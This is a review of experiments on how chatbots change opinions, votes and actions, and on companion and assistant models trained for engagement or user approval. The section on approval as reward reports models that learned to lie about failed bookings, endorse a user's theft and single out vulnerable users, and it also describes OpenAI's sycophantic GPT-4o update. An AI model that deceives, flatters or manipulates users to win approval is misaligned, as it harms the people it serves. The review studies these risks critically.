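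Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, talked with a model that had instructions to argue for it, and rated it again. They received a fixed fee and could leave after two turns, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. Compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation, the average condition moved opinion by 9.4 points. The researchers then estimated how much each "lever" added:

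| Change | Added effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in the model's initial training | 1.59 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.50 |
| Reward-model selection, open models | 2.32 |
| Reward-model selection, commercial models | 0.63 |
| Fine-tuning on successful conversations, open models | 0.26 (not significant) |
| Prompt to use facts and evidence instead of the basic prompt | 2.29 |
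| Personal information about the user | 0.43 |

These estimates come from different experiments and different sets of models, so small gaps between rows mean little.

The effect of scale is clearest among open models that the researchers gave identical chat training, where each tenfold increase in computing power added 1.83 points. They found no reliable trend among commercial models, whose size they had to take from outside estimates and whose makers had each trained them further in undisclosed ways. That further training, or post-training, can matter more than size. The two versions of GPT-4o are thought to be equally large, but they differ in persuasiveness by more than the study's trend line predicts for a hundredfold increase in computing power.

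The team used conversations from the first experiment for the persuasion training. They fine-tuned models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive ones, which made no clear difference. They also trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations and used it to select from 12 candidate replies, or 20 in the last experiment. Selection raised the effect of Llama-3.1-8B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to about 9. This was at least as large as the effect of the much larger GPT-4o of August 2024 without selection. The largest reported gain from post-training was 51%. Commercial models gained less, perhaps because their 12 candidate replies are too similar for selection to help much.

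A developer who applied these methods more fully might get better results. The reward model in this study compared only replies written under the same prompt, and the study did not include full reinforcement learning.

Personalisation increased persuasion by at most one point. The researchers told some models the participant's initial rating and reasons, and in later experiments also gave them age, gender, party and other details. However, every model could respond to what the participant typed, so the result measures only the benefit of giving a model information about the user beforehand, not of tailoring in general.

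### More claims, more of them wrong

The most effective prompt was an instruction to present facts and evidence. It moved opinion by 10.6 points, 27% more than the basic prompt's 8.3. Prompts to use moral reframing or deep canvassing (drawing out the other person's views first) did worse than the basic prompt.

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the pattern to information density, the number of checkable claims in a conversation. Across the prompts, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion, and differences in density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across experimental conditions. The correlation between density and persuasion was 0.76, but the 95% interval is wide, from 0.05 to 0.99. The researchers randomized the prompts rather than the number of claims, and a prompt that asks for evidence may also change the length or tone of the replies.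 Information is the most likely explanation for the differences, but the experiment does not isolate its effect.

Many of the claims were false. A version of GPT-4o with web search rated 466,769 of them for accuracy, and on a sample of 198 messages its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of all claims as more accurate than not. The share fell where persuasion rose:

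| Condition | Accurate claims | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (March 2025), evidence prompt | 62% | 78% with other prompts |
| GPT-4.5, evidence prompt, second experiment | 56% | 70% with other prompts |
| GPT-4.5, evidence prompt, third experiment | 72% | 82% with other prompts |
| Open models with reward-model selection | | 2.2 points lower than without |

The study suggests that falsehoods do not persuade better. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. *How do AI models persuade?*, a summary by the UK AI Security Institute, which took part in the research, suggests that a model asked for more and more facts runs out of reliable ones.

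To estimate the effect of combining all the methods of persuasion, the team used a statistical model to pick out the 500 conversations with the most promising combinations. These conversations moved opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. They contained 22 checkable claims each, of which almost 30%, or six or seven, were inaccurate.

GPT-4o moved opinions 2.9 points more in conversation than with a 200-word message, and GPT-4.5 moved them 3.6 points more. A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. But the participants were paid volunteers in a survey, and Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to sit through a dense political argument with a chatbot. The study also measured opinions, not actions.

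### Training companions to keep people talking

Companion apps were using reward models on real users well before this. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company Chai Research did it. Its chatbot was GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model that the company had fine-tuned on novels because ordinary dialogue data made it dull.

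Paying people to judge which replies are engaging is slow and expensive, so they took the labels from what users did. If the user carried on talking after a reply, they labelled it engaging. If the conversation ended, they labelled the last reply, or the last few, unengaging. Chai also has a button that asks for a different reply, and pressing it counted against the original reply. They trained a small reward model on millions of these examples to predict the label, then used it to choose the best of four candidate replies at each turn.

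Irvine and colleagues randomly assigned new users to a version with one of three reward models or to one without, and followed them for 30 days. All the figures are relative to the version without:

| The reward model predicted that the user would | Conversation length | Requests for another reply | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on talking | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| Not ask for another reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
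| Do both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

The model that lengthened conversations most was the worst of the three at bringing people back. Longer conversations and returning users are different goals, although both are called engagement. The percentages are relative, so an increase of 30.3% could mean that 13 users in 100 stayed instead of 10, or 52 instead of 40. The company published no absolute figures, and the paper still contains unfilled placeholders such as "X%". None of its measures recorded whether users were better off.

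Meta has since worked on a much larger scale. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports that between January 2024 and September 2025 the company trained 15 generations of models for the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The stated goal was engagement. In week-long randomised tests, seven of eight new models beat the baseline, by up to 8.8% on a measure of engagement "breadth" and 19.4% on a measure of "depth".

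Meta relied less on users' behaviour than Chai had. Its main reward model learned from trained annotators, who read two replies and chose the more engaging one. Engineers also built models to predict whether a user would continue within ten minutes, send a heart or leave a thumbs-down. They found these signals noisy and ended up using only predicted continuation and thumbs-up, and only to select examples for fine-tuning. Nie and colleagues describe reinforcement learning on such signals as an open research question.

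### When approval is the reward

Developers can also train on explicit approval, such as a thumbs-up. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used language models to simulate users and tested what happens when users approve of replies that harm them.

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which its maker had already trained to be safe, and gave it four roles: a therapist, a booking assistant, an adviser on risky choices and a partner for political questions. In each round, the model talked with simulated users, who rated its replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They then trained the model to produce more conversations like the thumbs-up ones and fewer like the thumbs-down ones, and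 began the next round.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The booking assistant's tool always failed, but the simulated customers couldn't see the error, so the assistant learned to claim that it had made the booking. In the therapy role, one simulated user was a pharmacist with a gambling problem who was thinking of taking medication from work to sell. The trained model called the plan clever and wrote, "You're not stealing, you're just borrowing against your future winnings."

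The researchers had set up these users to reward such answers. Real people in therapy often value an uncomfortable truth, so the team repeated the experiment with a mixed population. Most users gave sensible ratings, and only 2% approved of harmful encouragement. The chatbot could read notes on each user, which described the 2% as gullible or dependent on it and the others as independent. It learned to encourage the vulnerable users' harmful behaviour and give everyone else proper advice.

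The model learned to target vulnerable users even without the word "gullible". In one version, with equal numbers of vulnerable and other users, the notes differed only in saying that vulnerable users preferred red and the others blue, and the model learned to target people who liked red. In another version, the opening messages were identical, so the model had to infer from the conversation which users were vulnerable. It gave harmful replies in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of conversations with other users.

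Two remedies had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples did little, even when they made up as much as three quarters of the training data. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some roles. But once its lies were filtered out, the booking assistant learned to talk customers out of their trips instead, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language mostly did not detect the change. A model trained on users of whom 2% were vulnerable scored the same on them as the original model.

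### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A few months later, a much milder version of this problem reached the public. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

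OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. Its early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blames the problem on too much attention to short-term feedback. Neither account includes results for a model trained without the thumbs data, so outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery came from it.

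The update did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it in a randomised test liked it. Some expert testers said that the model felt "slightly off", but none of the tests used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. The user test was unlikely to reveal the problem because it mainly measured the same approval that the model had learned to win. OpenAI released the update on the basis of the favourable test results. On Sunday 27 April it changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began to restore the old version, which took about a day.

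Williams and colleagues' model singled out vulnerable people, but nobody has shown that this update did. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) suggests when to expect a model to single out such people and when to expect it to flatter everyone. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, in emotional conversations with simulated users, some of whom privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They varied the share of these users from 0 to 50% and hid from the model what each user wanted.

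The researchers then gave the trained models 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had found half of the posters at fault. Before training, the model told 34% of the posters at fault that they were not to blame. Training without validation-seekers left that figure about the same, and every ten percentage points of validation-seekers added three to four points. The models could still tell posters who were at fault from those who were not as well as before, but they cleared more of both. Asking for honesty made little difference. Among posters at fault, the share cleared rose by 11 points when they asked the model to tell them if they were wrong, and by 13 points when they made no request.

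When the simulated users stated their goal during training, the model learned to favour those seeking validation and became stricter with the rest. This fits the earlier result, in which the notes or the conversation revealed which users were vulnerable. A chatbot that remembers its users has more information for telling them apart.

Removing approval from the rewards may not be enough to prevent sycophancy. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (2026) mathematically models a company that wants its chatbot to look reliable and users who check surprising answers more often than expected ones. In this model, the chatbot looks more reliable if it shades its answers toward what users already believe, even if no one rewards agreement. Researchers often measure sycophancy by counting how many answers a chatbot changes when a user objects, but *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages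 in Open Language Models* (2026) argues that this mixes up the pressure of the objection with how firmly the chatbot held its answer, and that post-training mostly alters the firmness.

### What simulated users can and cannot show

Simulated users let researchers run experiments that they could not ethically run on people, such as testing whether a chatbot learns to persuade gamblers to steal. Researchers can also control the conditions exactly, as Zhang and colleagues did when they changed only the share of users who sought validation. Such studies can show that a training method can produce a behaviour, and under which conditions.

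The experiment by Williams and colleagues can't show how common the behaviour is among real users. The researchers chose the 2% share of users who reward harmful advice rather than estimating it from real people. In the advice role, users who took the risky step always had a good experience and rated the chatbot accordingly, which the researchers call unrealistic. Conversations lasted one or two turns, and training became unstable when the researchers tried up to ten, so the study provides little evidence about influence that builds up over weeks.

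The size of an effect on a simulated listener is no guide to its size on a person. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) trained a small Llama model to persuade a larger one, and the gains carried over to listeners built on Mistral and Qwen models, so the persuader had not just found a weakness of one listener. But all three listeners are language models, which may share weaknesses that people lack. *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation* (2026) notes that simulated users can also be biased, slip out of character, and react to small changes in their instructions.

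One remedy is to build simulated listeners from theories of how people revise their beliefs. *Using Cognitive Models* rewards a language model for ending up with the belief that such a theory predicts, but the simulation can then be no more realistic than the theory. Hackenburg and colleagues avoided this problem by training their reward model on real people's changes of opinion and testing it on other people, which required tens of thousands of paid conversations.

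## Experiments on beliefs, attitudes and votes

Most experiments on how chatbots affect people's opinions follow much the same design as the UK study of 707 political issues. Participants rate a view, chat for some minutes with a bot instructed to argue for one side, and rate the view again, while a randomly chosen control group usually chats about something neutral. Researchers then compare the two groups' second ratings, using the first ratings to make the comparison much more precise. In the American election experiment below, people's first ratings and the version of the bot they got accounted for 94% of the variation in their second ratings, so even a three-point shift could be distinguished from chance variation.

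Some researchers replace the neutral chat with a bot that argues for the other side. The difference between the groups then combines the effects of two bots that move people in opposite directions, so it will look larger than an effect measured against a neutral chat.

### Three elections and a ballot question

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested bots that argued for opposing candidates in experiments on three national elections. In the first, before the 2024 US presidential election, 2,306 Americans rated their preference on a scale from 0 (strongly for Kamala Harris) to 100 (strongly for Donald Trump). They chose the policy issue or personal quality that mattered most to them from a list of 19 and wrote a few lines about it. A bot built on GPT-4o, with access to web search, then argued for Harris or for Trump over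 three rounds of messages. The researchers told participants that the AI was neutral, and revealed its real instructions after the experiment.

They repeated the experiment before the 2025 elections in Canada (Mark Carney against Pierre Poilievre) and Poland (Rafał Trzaskowski against Karol Nawrocki). They also ran one in Massachusetts on a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs.

| Experiment | Participants | Gap between the opposing bots (points) | Gap when the bots could not use facts |
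|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2,306 | 2.9 | Not tested |
| Canada | 1,530 | 10.0 | 4.2 |
| Poland | 2,118 | 9.9 | 2.2 |
| Massachusetts, people without a strong view | 193 | 22.7 | Not tested |

Newspapers quoted different figures, which describe how far people moved towards a candidate they had opposed. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that the pro-Harris bot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points when it talked about policy, and that the pro-Trump bot moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points. (Smithsonian Magazine's *Can Chatting With an AI Bot Shift Our Political Beliefs* puts the second figure at more than two.) In Canada and Poland, opposition voters moved by about 10 points. This matches the gap in the table by an arithmetical coincidence. A candidate's existing supporters had little room to move, so the gap between the bots comes mostly from opponents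 on both sides.

One of the referees objected that a shift on the preference scale may not change a vote, because a committed Trump voter who slips from 100 to 98 will still vote for Trump. Lin and colleagues therefore also asked people whom they would vote for that day. In the United States, the pro-Harris bot raised Harris's share by 2.1 percentage points and the pro-Trump bot raised Trump's by 1.4. In Canada and Poland, a candidate's share was 6 to 10 points higher among people who had talked to that candidate's bot than among people who had talked to the rival's. The American bots also had instructions to encourage supporters to vote and discourage opponents. Supporters became more likely to say they would vote, by about 2.5 points, but opponents did not become detectably less likely to.

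The effect on Americans is roughly four times that of the television-style advertisements researchers tested in 2016 and 2020. David Rand, one of the senior researchers, told Scientific American that it was "not a huge effect" but substantially bigger than expected from advertisements. An advertisement also takes far less time than a six-minute conversation, so the comparison favours the chatbot. The reason Canadians and Poles moved so much further is uncertain. Lin and colleagues suggest that Americans had already heard so much about Trump that a few more facts made little difference, which would also explain the large shifts on psychedelics, a subject few people had followed closely.

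### The accuracy of the bots' claims

Lin and colleagues used a language model with web search to rate the accuracy of the bots' statements from 0 to 100. Most statements scored well, but the pro-Trump bot's averaged 22.5 points lower than the pro-Harris bot's. The bots for the right-leaning candidates in Canada and Poland also scored lower, by about two and six points respectively under the standard prompt.

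To check the scoring model for bias, the researchers had it rate 207 news articles that professional fact-checkers had already rated. Its scores correlated with the professionals' average at 0.79, compared with a correlation of 0.62 among the professionals themselves. A panel of about 800 people, split almost equally between Democrats and Republicans, also agreed on average with the model's verdict on each of 80 statements from the experiment. Twelve other language models, given the same prompts, produced the same imbalance. Gordon Pennycook, the other senior researcher, points out a similar pattern among people, with right-leaning social media users sharing more inaccurate information than left-leaning ones.

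A low score, however, can mean that a claim is false, slanted, or an opinion that nobody could check. One passage praising Harris's openness and another praising Trump's integrity both got 0, largely because the scoring model rated them as one-sided. Claims with high scores may also give an unfair picture, because, as Rand told Waldron, accurate claims "can still mislead by omission".

The less accurate bots were no more persuasive. The pro-Trump bot moved people slightly less than the pro-Harris bot, and the researchers found no link between accuracy and persuasion across conversations. They did not randomly vary accuracy, so they can't rule out that false claims would make a bot more persuasive in another setting.

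### What made the bots persuasive

The first version of *Persuading Voters Using Human-AI Dialogues* covered only the American experiments, and its explanation of the results relied on a correlation. Two language models had scored each conversation for 27 strategies, such as storytelling or stirring up anger, and the most persuasive conversations were polite, factual and personalised. In the published peer-review file, a referee objected that "Simply observing 'the AI used X strategy' is correlational." The objection is serious because an open-minded participant may ask more questions, get more facts in reply, and be easier to persuade anyway.

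Lin and colleagues responded by running the Canadian and Polish experiments, in which they randomly assigned some participants to bots that could not use a particular strategy. When the bots could not use facts and evidence, the gap between the opposing bots shrank by 59% in Canada and 78% in Poland. Personalisation had predicted persuasion in the American conversations, but the effect barely changed when the researchers told the Polish bots to make arguments that would appeal to anyone, so the referee had been right to object to one of the paper's main conclusions.

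Two other referees, Alessandro Nai and Chiara Vargiu, asked whether the bots were polite and factual only because the prompt told them to be. In Poland, some participants therefore talked to a bot whose prompt stated the goal but gave no advice on how to reach it. This bot used much the same strategies as the other bots and was about as persuasive.

The prompt for the "no facts" version also prohibited rationality, counterevidence and critical thinking, which another referee called "extremely lobotomizing". The experiment therefore shows that a bot loses most of its effect when it can't give reasons, but it doesn't separate the effect of facts from that of argument in general.

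Several studies agree that personalisation adds little to persuasion. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither tailoring a language model's messages to the reader nor letting the reader discuss the issue with the model was clearly more persuasive than one generic message. The study of 707 issues also found only a small benefit from using personal information, but in that study conversation was more persuasive than a written message. The evidence on interaction is therefore less consistent than the evidence on tailoring.

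### Against laypeople, debaters and canvassers

These experiments compare a chatbot with silence or with another chatbot. A campaign that already employs people to message voters would find a comparison with those people more useful. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had participants chat by text in real time with either a language model or a person trying to persuade them of one of ten positions on UK policy. Participants did not know which they were talking to. The typical conversation lasted six turns and 14 minutes, and the control group chatted with GPT-4o about a non-political topic.

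The human persuaders were chosen for their skill or experience, and in most groups the best performer won £1,000. Survey workers competed in a four-round tournament with 1,154 entrants, and about the top tenth went on to the experiment. The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the ten positions themselves and were paid to research them. The canvassers came from a fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

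| Persuaders | Number | Preparation | Effect against neutral chat (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary survey workers | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8 hours of research, 5 practice conversations | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 8 more hours, with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |
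| Professional canvassers | 19 | Issues a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |

AI's lead over each human group has a margin of error of about 1.5 points either way, so the lead is clear, but the ranking of the human groups is less certain. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking with AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with a person. No individual persuader did reliably better than AI.

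For the coaching, the researchers built a tool around the AI that had beaten the debaters. The debaters could read the AI's prompt, argue with the AI, see how far each of their own past conversations had moved the other person, and see what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more checkable claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only one point, which could be chance. Hackenburg and colleagues report that coaching narrowed the gap with the AI from 6.0 points to 4.1, but the 6.0 comes from an analysis that combines both studies. Compared with the 4.6-point gap in the table, the improvement is only half a point.

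### Holding AI to human length and speed

The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI sent 294 words in less than a second. To test the effect of speed and length, Hackenburg and colleagues made some of the AI persuaders wait about 92 seconds before each reply and adjusted their prompts daily until their messages were about as long as the debaters' on average. With these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points.

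This is the best evidence so far on where AI's advantage comes from, because the researchers assigned the limit at random. If language models persuaded by reading people's psychology unusually well, or by choosing unusually good arguments, some of the lead should have survived in short messages. None did, to within a point or two. Participants' ratings also fit the idea that the advantage depends on message length. They rated the restricted AI about 12 points lower for the strength of its arguments and how much they learned, but only six or seven points lower for how understood they felt and how much they enjoyed the chat.

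It is harder to say which consequence of length and speed increases persuasion. The restriction cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasion, and once the researchers adjusted for it, they found no significant difference between AI and people. The number of *accurate* claims was a poorer predictor. Participants' sense that a partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of that partner's claims were false.

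Still, as in the study of 707 issues, nobody assigned the number of claims at random, and slower, shorter messages differ from fast, long ones in other ways. If the number of claims does matter, it could do so for several reasons. Each claim may add a little, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that suits a particular listener. People may also take a long list as a sign of a strong case, in which case they would be responding more to the appearance of evidence than to its content.

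The result also depends on how the contest was set up. The human persuaders could not paste in text or type while they waited for a reply. A campaign worker with a file of prepared paragraphs could send far more information per minute, and might close part of the gap without any AI. The persuaders were also strangers to the participants, and friends or doctors may be more persuasive.

### Conspiracy theories, political opponents and moral judgements

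Arguments rich in facts had earlier reduced belief in conspiracy theories. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked more than 2,000 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. A version of GPT-4 then responded to that evidence over three rounds. Belief fell by about 20% on average compared with a neutral chat, and had not risen again two months later.

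In a later trial by Rand, Pennycook and colleagues, a chatbot's arguments against conspiracy theories also reduced belief when participants thought they were talking to a human expert, Waldron reports. This counts against the possible explanation that the arguments work because people defer to a computer as an impartial authority. However, Costello and colleagues reported in 2026 that language models can also talk people into conspiracy theories.

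*Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) tested an AI assistant meant to reduce hostility between political opponents rather than change their views. Pairs of people who disagreed on a divisive subject chatted online. One person in each pair had the assistant, which suggested ways to rephrase each message that the person could accept, edit or ignore. The other person rated the conversation more highly, and both became more willing to let opponents express and advocate their views, but neither changed position on the policy.

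The election experiments suggest that persuasive bots might either reduce or increase polarisation, depending on which bot people talk to. People moved most when a bot argued against their own candidate, which brings the two camps closer together, while a bot on their own side strengthened the views they already had. The experiments assigned bots at random, but elsewhere people may prefer a bot that agrees with them, and strengthening existing views would then be the more common effect.

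Moral judgements might be harder to shift than opinions on policy, but there is little evidence yet. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, had 53 young adults in Hong Kong rate how immoral certain acts were on a nine-point scale, such as a manager promoting a relative despite her poor work. Participants then discussed four of the acts with a bot that tried to change their rating and four with a bot that kept to non-moral subjects. For the first four, ratings that started high fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and ratings that started low rose from 3.2 to 4.4. After 14 to 16 days, they were 6.8 and 4.7. Ratings of the other four acts hardly changed on average.

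The title claims more than this small experiment can support. The bot always argued for moving ratings towards the middle of the scale, down if they were high and up if they were low. Extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle anyway when people are asked again, which is called regression to the mean. The comparison acts averaged about 5.5, near the middle, so their average could stay the same even if high ratings fell and low ones rose. Teng and colleagues report additional analyses that rule this out, but assigning the bot's direction at random would have been a stronger safeguard.

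Two of their other conclusions are also weak. They write that the effect grew over the two weeks, but the change between the second and third ratings was not statistically significant. Their evidence that participants didn't notice the influence is that participants found both bots equally likeable and convincing, but someone who had noticed it could say the same. Judgements of how severely to punish the acts shifted much less consistently.

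### Demand effects, paid attention and fading

Participants in these studies often know, or can guess, which view the bot is meant to promote. Some may move their rating toward that view to oblige the researchers, or because it seems rude to ignore a chatbot that has argued with them for fifteen minutes. Psychologists call this a demand effect. Testing both sides of an issue doesn't prevent it, since each participant can still see which side their bot is on.

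Hackenburg and colleagues reply that people who were only being polite would have no reason to keep the new opinion for months, and some of the effect did last that long. This is good evidence that the effect is partly real, but it applies only to the part that lasted. Politeness is less of a problem for comparisons between kinds of persuader. A debater, a fast AI and a slow AI all argue for an equally obvious conclusion, so politeness should inflate their effects by similar amounts and leave the differences between them largely unchanged. The same applies to comparisons of the Canadian and Polish bots with and without facts. Demand effects could therefore make the absolute figures too high, but they wouldn't explain why some persuaders did better unless people feel more obliged to agree with a partner who writes more.

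Durability varies a great deal between studies:

| Subject | Time to follow-up | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Moral judgements | 14 to 16 days | No detectable fading |
| UK policy, GPT-4o, study of 707 issues | 1 month | 36% to 42% |
| US candidates | More than a month | 26%, not distinguishable from zero |
| Conspiracy theories | 2 months | Nearly all |
| UK policy, AI persuaders in the contest with experts | 5 to 10 months | 14% |
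| UK policy, human persuaders in the same contest | 5 to 10 months | 5%, not distinguishable from zero |

For the American election, a direct comparison of the groups found no significant lasting effect on candidate preference. Commentators usually give a more favourable figure. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, write that roughly a third of the effect persisted. This figure comes from a different calculation, in which Lin and colleagues estimated how much of each person's change during the experiment remained more than a month later. Their estimate was 34%, or about 25% if everyone who skipped the follow-up had gone back to their old view. They defend the method with simulations in which it detects lasting effects that a direct comparison misses. But it counts every change that lasted, including any that came from simply thinking about the election for a few minutes,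 whichever bot the person had. The direct comparison doesn't have this problem.

The longest follow-up is by Hackenburg and colleagues, who reached 2,782 of their participants in September 2026. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, leaving AI 1.5 points ahead. They point out that long, rapid messages may give people less chance to weigh and counter the claims, and that changes of opinion made with less thought tend to fade sooner. But AI kept at least as large a share of its effect as the human persuaders did. Changes in conspiracy beliefs may last longer because a specific factual claim stays refuted, whereas people keep hearing new arguments about policy, but no experiment has compared the two directly.

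Participants were also paid for their attention. A referee of *Persuading Voters Using Human-AI Dialogues* suggested that people who agree to talk to a chatbot in a survey may be more open to persuasion than voters in general. Lin and colleagues accepted this, and added that getting opposition voters to talk to such a bot at all would be a major challenge. Their data also suggest this, since effects were larger among people who trusted AI and smaller among people active in politics. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI beat human persuaders in nearly every subgroup they examined, but everyone in those subgroups had signed up to take part.

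The effect on an election could therefore be small even if the experimental figures are right. If a campaign persuades one opposition voter in 50 to have such a conversation, and each of them moves by 10 points, the average among all opposition voters moves by 0.2 points. If the shift fades as it did in the UK, about 0.03 points would remain some months later. Those voters would also hear from the other side in the meantime. But people who use chatbots every day may have many such conversations, and none of these experiments tested whether the effects of repeated conversations on the same subject add up.

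## Experiments on signing, giving, buying and investing

Researchers have recently begun to end persuasion experiments by asking participants to sign a petition or donate money. Signing gives a campaign group their name and email address, and donating leaves them with less money, while moving an opinion slider from 40 to 60 has no such consequences. The methods that change opinions most have turned out not to be the ones that get the most people to act.

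### Real petitions

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, recruited 14,779 UK adults for two experiments, and some people took part in both. Each experiment used eight real petitions, such as one by the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament on the risk of nuclear war and one by Compassion in World Farming on the suffering of mother pigs. As in most of the opinion experiments, participants rated their support for one petition before and after a conversation, and a control group had a neutral chat. The conversations lasted about seven minutes. The researchers instructed the persuading model to get people to sign without revealing this aim.

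Everyone then had the chance to sign the petition. To count as a signatory, a participant had to open the form, enter a first name, surname and email address, agree to receive updates from the organisation, and click the button. Participants could stop at any point.

| Outcome, compared with neutral chat | September 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signed the petition | +12.8 points | +19.7 points |
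| Gave part of their own bonus to the organisation | +8p on average | Not measured |
| Left money they had raised with the organisation instead of moving it to another charity | +11.3 points | Not measured |
| Directed 25p of the researchers' money to the organisation | Not measured | +6.1 points |
| Clicks in a dull task that raised 3p per click (maximum 100) | +2.3 clicks | Not measured |

The increases in petition signing were large, at least as big as those in many earlier experiments with face-to-face canvassing or direct messages, though those experiments vary widely. The effect on tedious work was much weaker. The extra clicks raised about 7p per person, and the difference is no longer statistically significant when the child poverty petition is excluded.

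The control group saw the petition but no arguments for signing it, so the experiment doesn't show how much more persuasive a chatbot is than a well-written leaflet. The effect rose from 12.8 to 19.7 points over six months, but the researchers changed the models, most of the prompts and two of the petitions, so the rise doesn't show that chatbots improved. With the one prompt they reported for both experiments, the effect rose from 12 points to 16.

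### Eight ways to ask for a signature

In the second experiment, the researchers compared eight strategies, most taken from older research on how to get people to act. For each strategy, about 1,000 people talked to a model that used it.

| Strategy | What the model tried to do | Rise in signing (points) |
|---|---|---|
| All combined | Choose freely among the strategies below | 23.7 |
| Implementation intentions | Get the person to plan when, where and how to act | 21.2 |
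| Commitment escalation | Lead the person from shared values to a stated intention to a pledge | 20.6 |
| Emotional activation | Stir up empathy and moral outrage | Between 16.2 and 20.6 |
| Identity labelling | Describe the person as someone who acts on their values | Between 16.2 and 20.6 |
| Anticipated regret | Have the person imagine how they would feel if they did nothing | Between 16.2 and 20.6 |
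| Information on impact | Show what one person's action achieves | Between 16.2 and 20.6 |
| Information on the issue | Give facts, evidence and expert findings about the cause | 16.2 |

All eight techniques worked, and the gap between the best and worst was only 7.5 points. Differences of a point or two between neighbouring rows could easily be due to chance. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that a campaign's main difficulty may be getting people into the conversation, rather than choosing the right technique.

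The strategy at the bottom of the table did best in the earlier study of 707 political issues, which measured opinions. It was among the best at changing opinions here too. In the first experiment, it raised support for the petition by 0.20 SD, compared with 0.07 SD for a random selection of other prompts. But it raised signing by 12 points, compared with 13 for the others.

### Why changing minds did not predict signing

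If people signed because the chatbot had changed their minds, the versions that raised support the most should also have increased signing the most. Across the 15 versions in the first experiment (five language models, each with three kinds of prompt), the correlation between the effect on support and the effect on signing was 0.05. Across the eight strategies in the second experiment, it was 0.18. Neither correlation differs reliably from zero.

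How much participants said they had learned also correlated strongly with a version's effect on support (0.87) but only weakly with its effect on signing (−0.15). The second experiment gave almost identical figures.

The explanation seems to be that the conversations affected supporters and non-supporters differently. Opinions changed mainly among people who did not already support the petition, while signing rose mainly among those who did. A man who moves from 2 to 4 on the seven-point scale after hearing new facts has changed his mind considerably, but he is still neutral and has little reason to give a campaign his email address. A woman who started at 7 can't become more supportive and may already know the facts, but she may never have got round to signing. A chatbot that asks her when she will sign can prompt her to do it. Political scientists call the first kind of change persuasion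 and the second mobilisation. The researchers also checked whether the pattern arose only because strong supporters had no room to move up the scale, and concluded that it did not.

The two correlations are weak evidence because they rest on only 15 and eight data points. By the standard calculation, their 95% confidence intervals run from −0.47 to 0.55 and from −0.60 to 0.79, so a moderate link is quite possible. In the second experiment, the strategies also had such similar effects on signing that there was little variation to predict. Both correlations compare versions of a chatbot, so they don't show whether an individual's opinion matters to what they do. It clearly does, since existing supporters were the most likely to be persuaded to sign.

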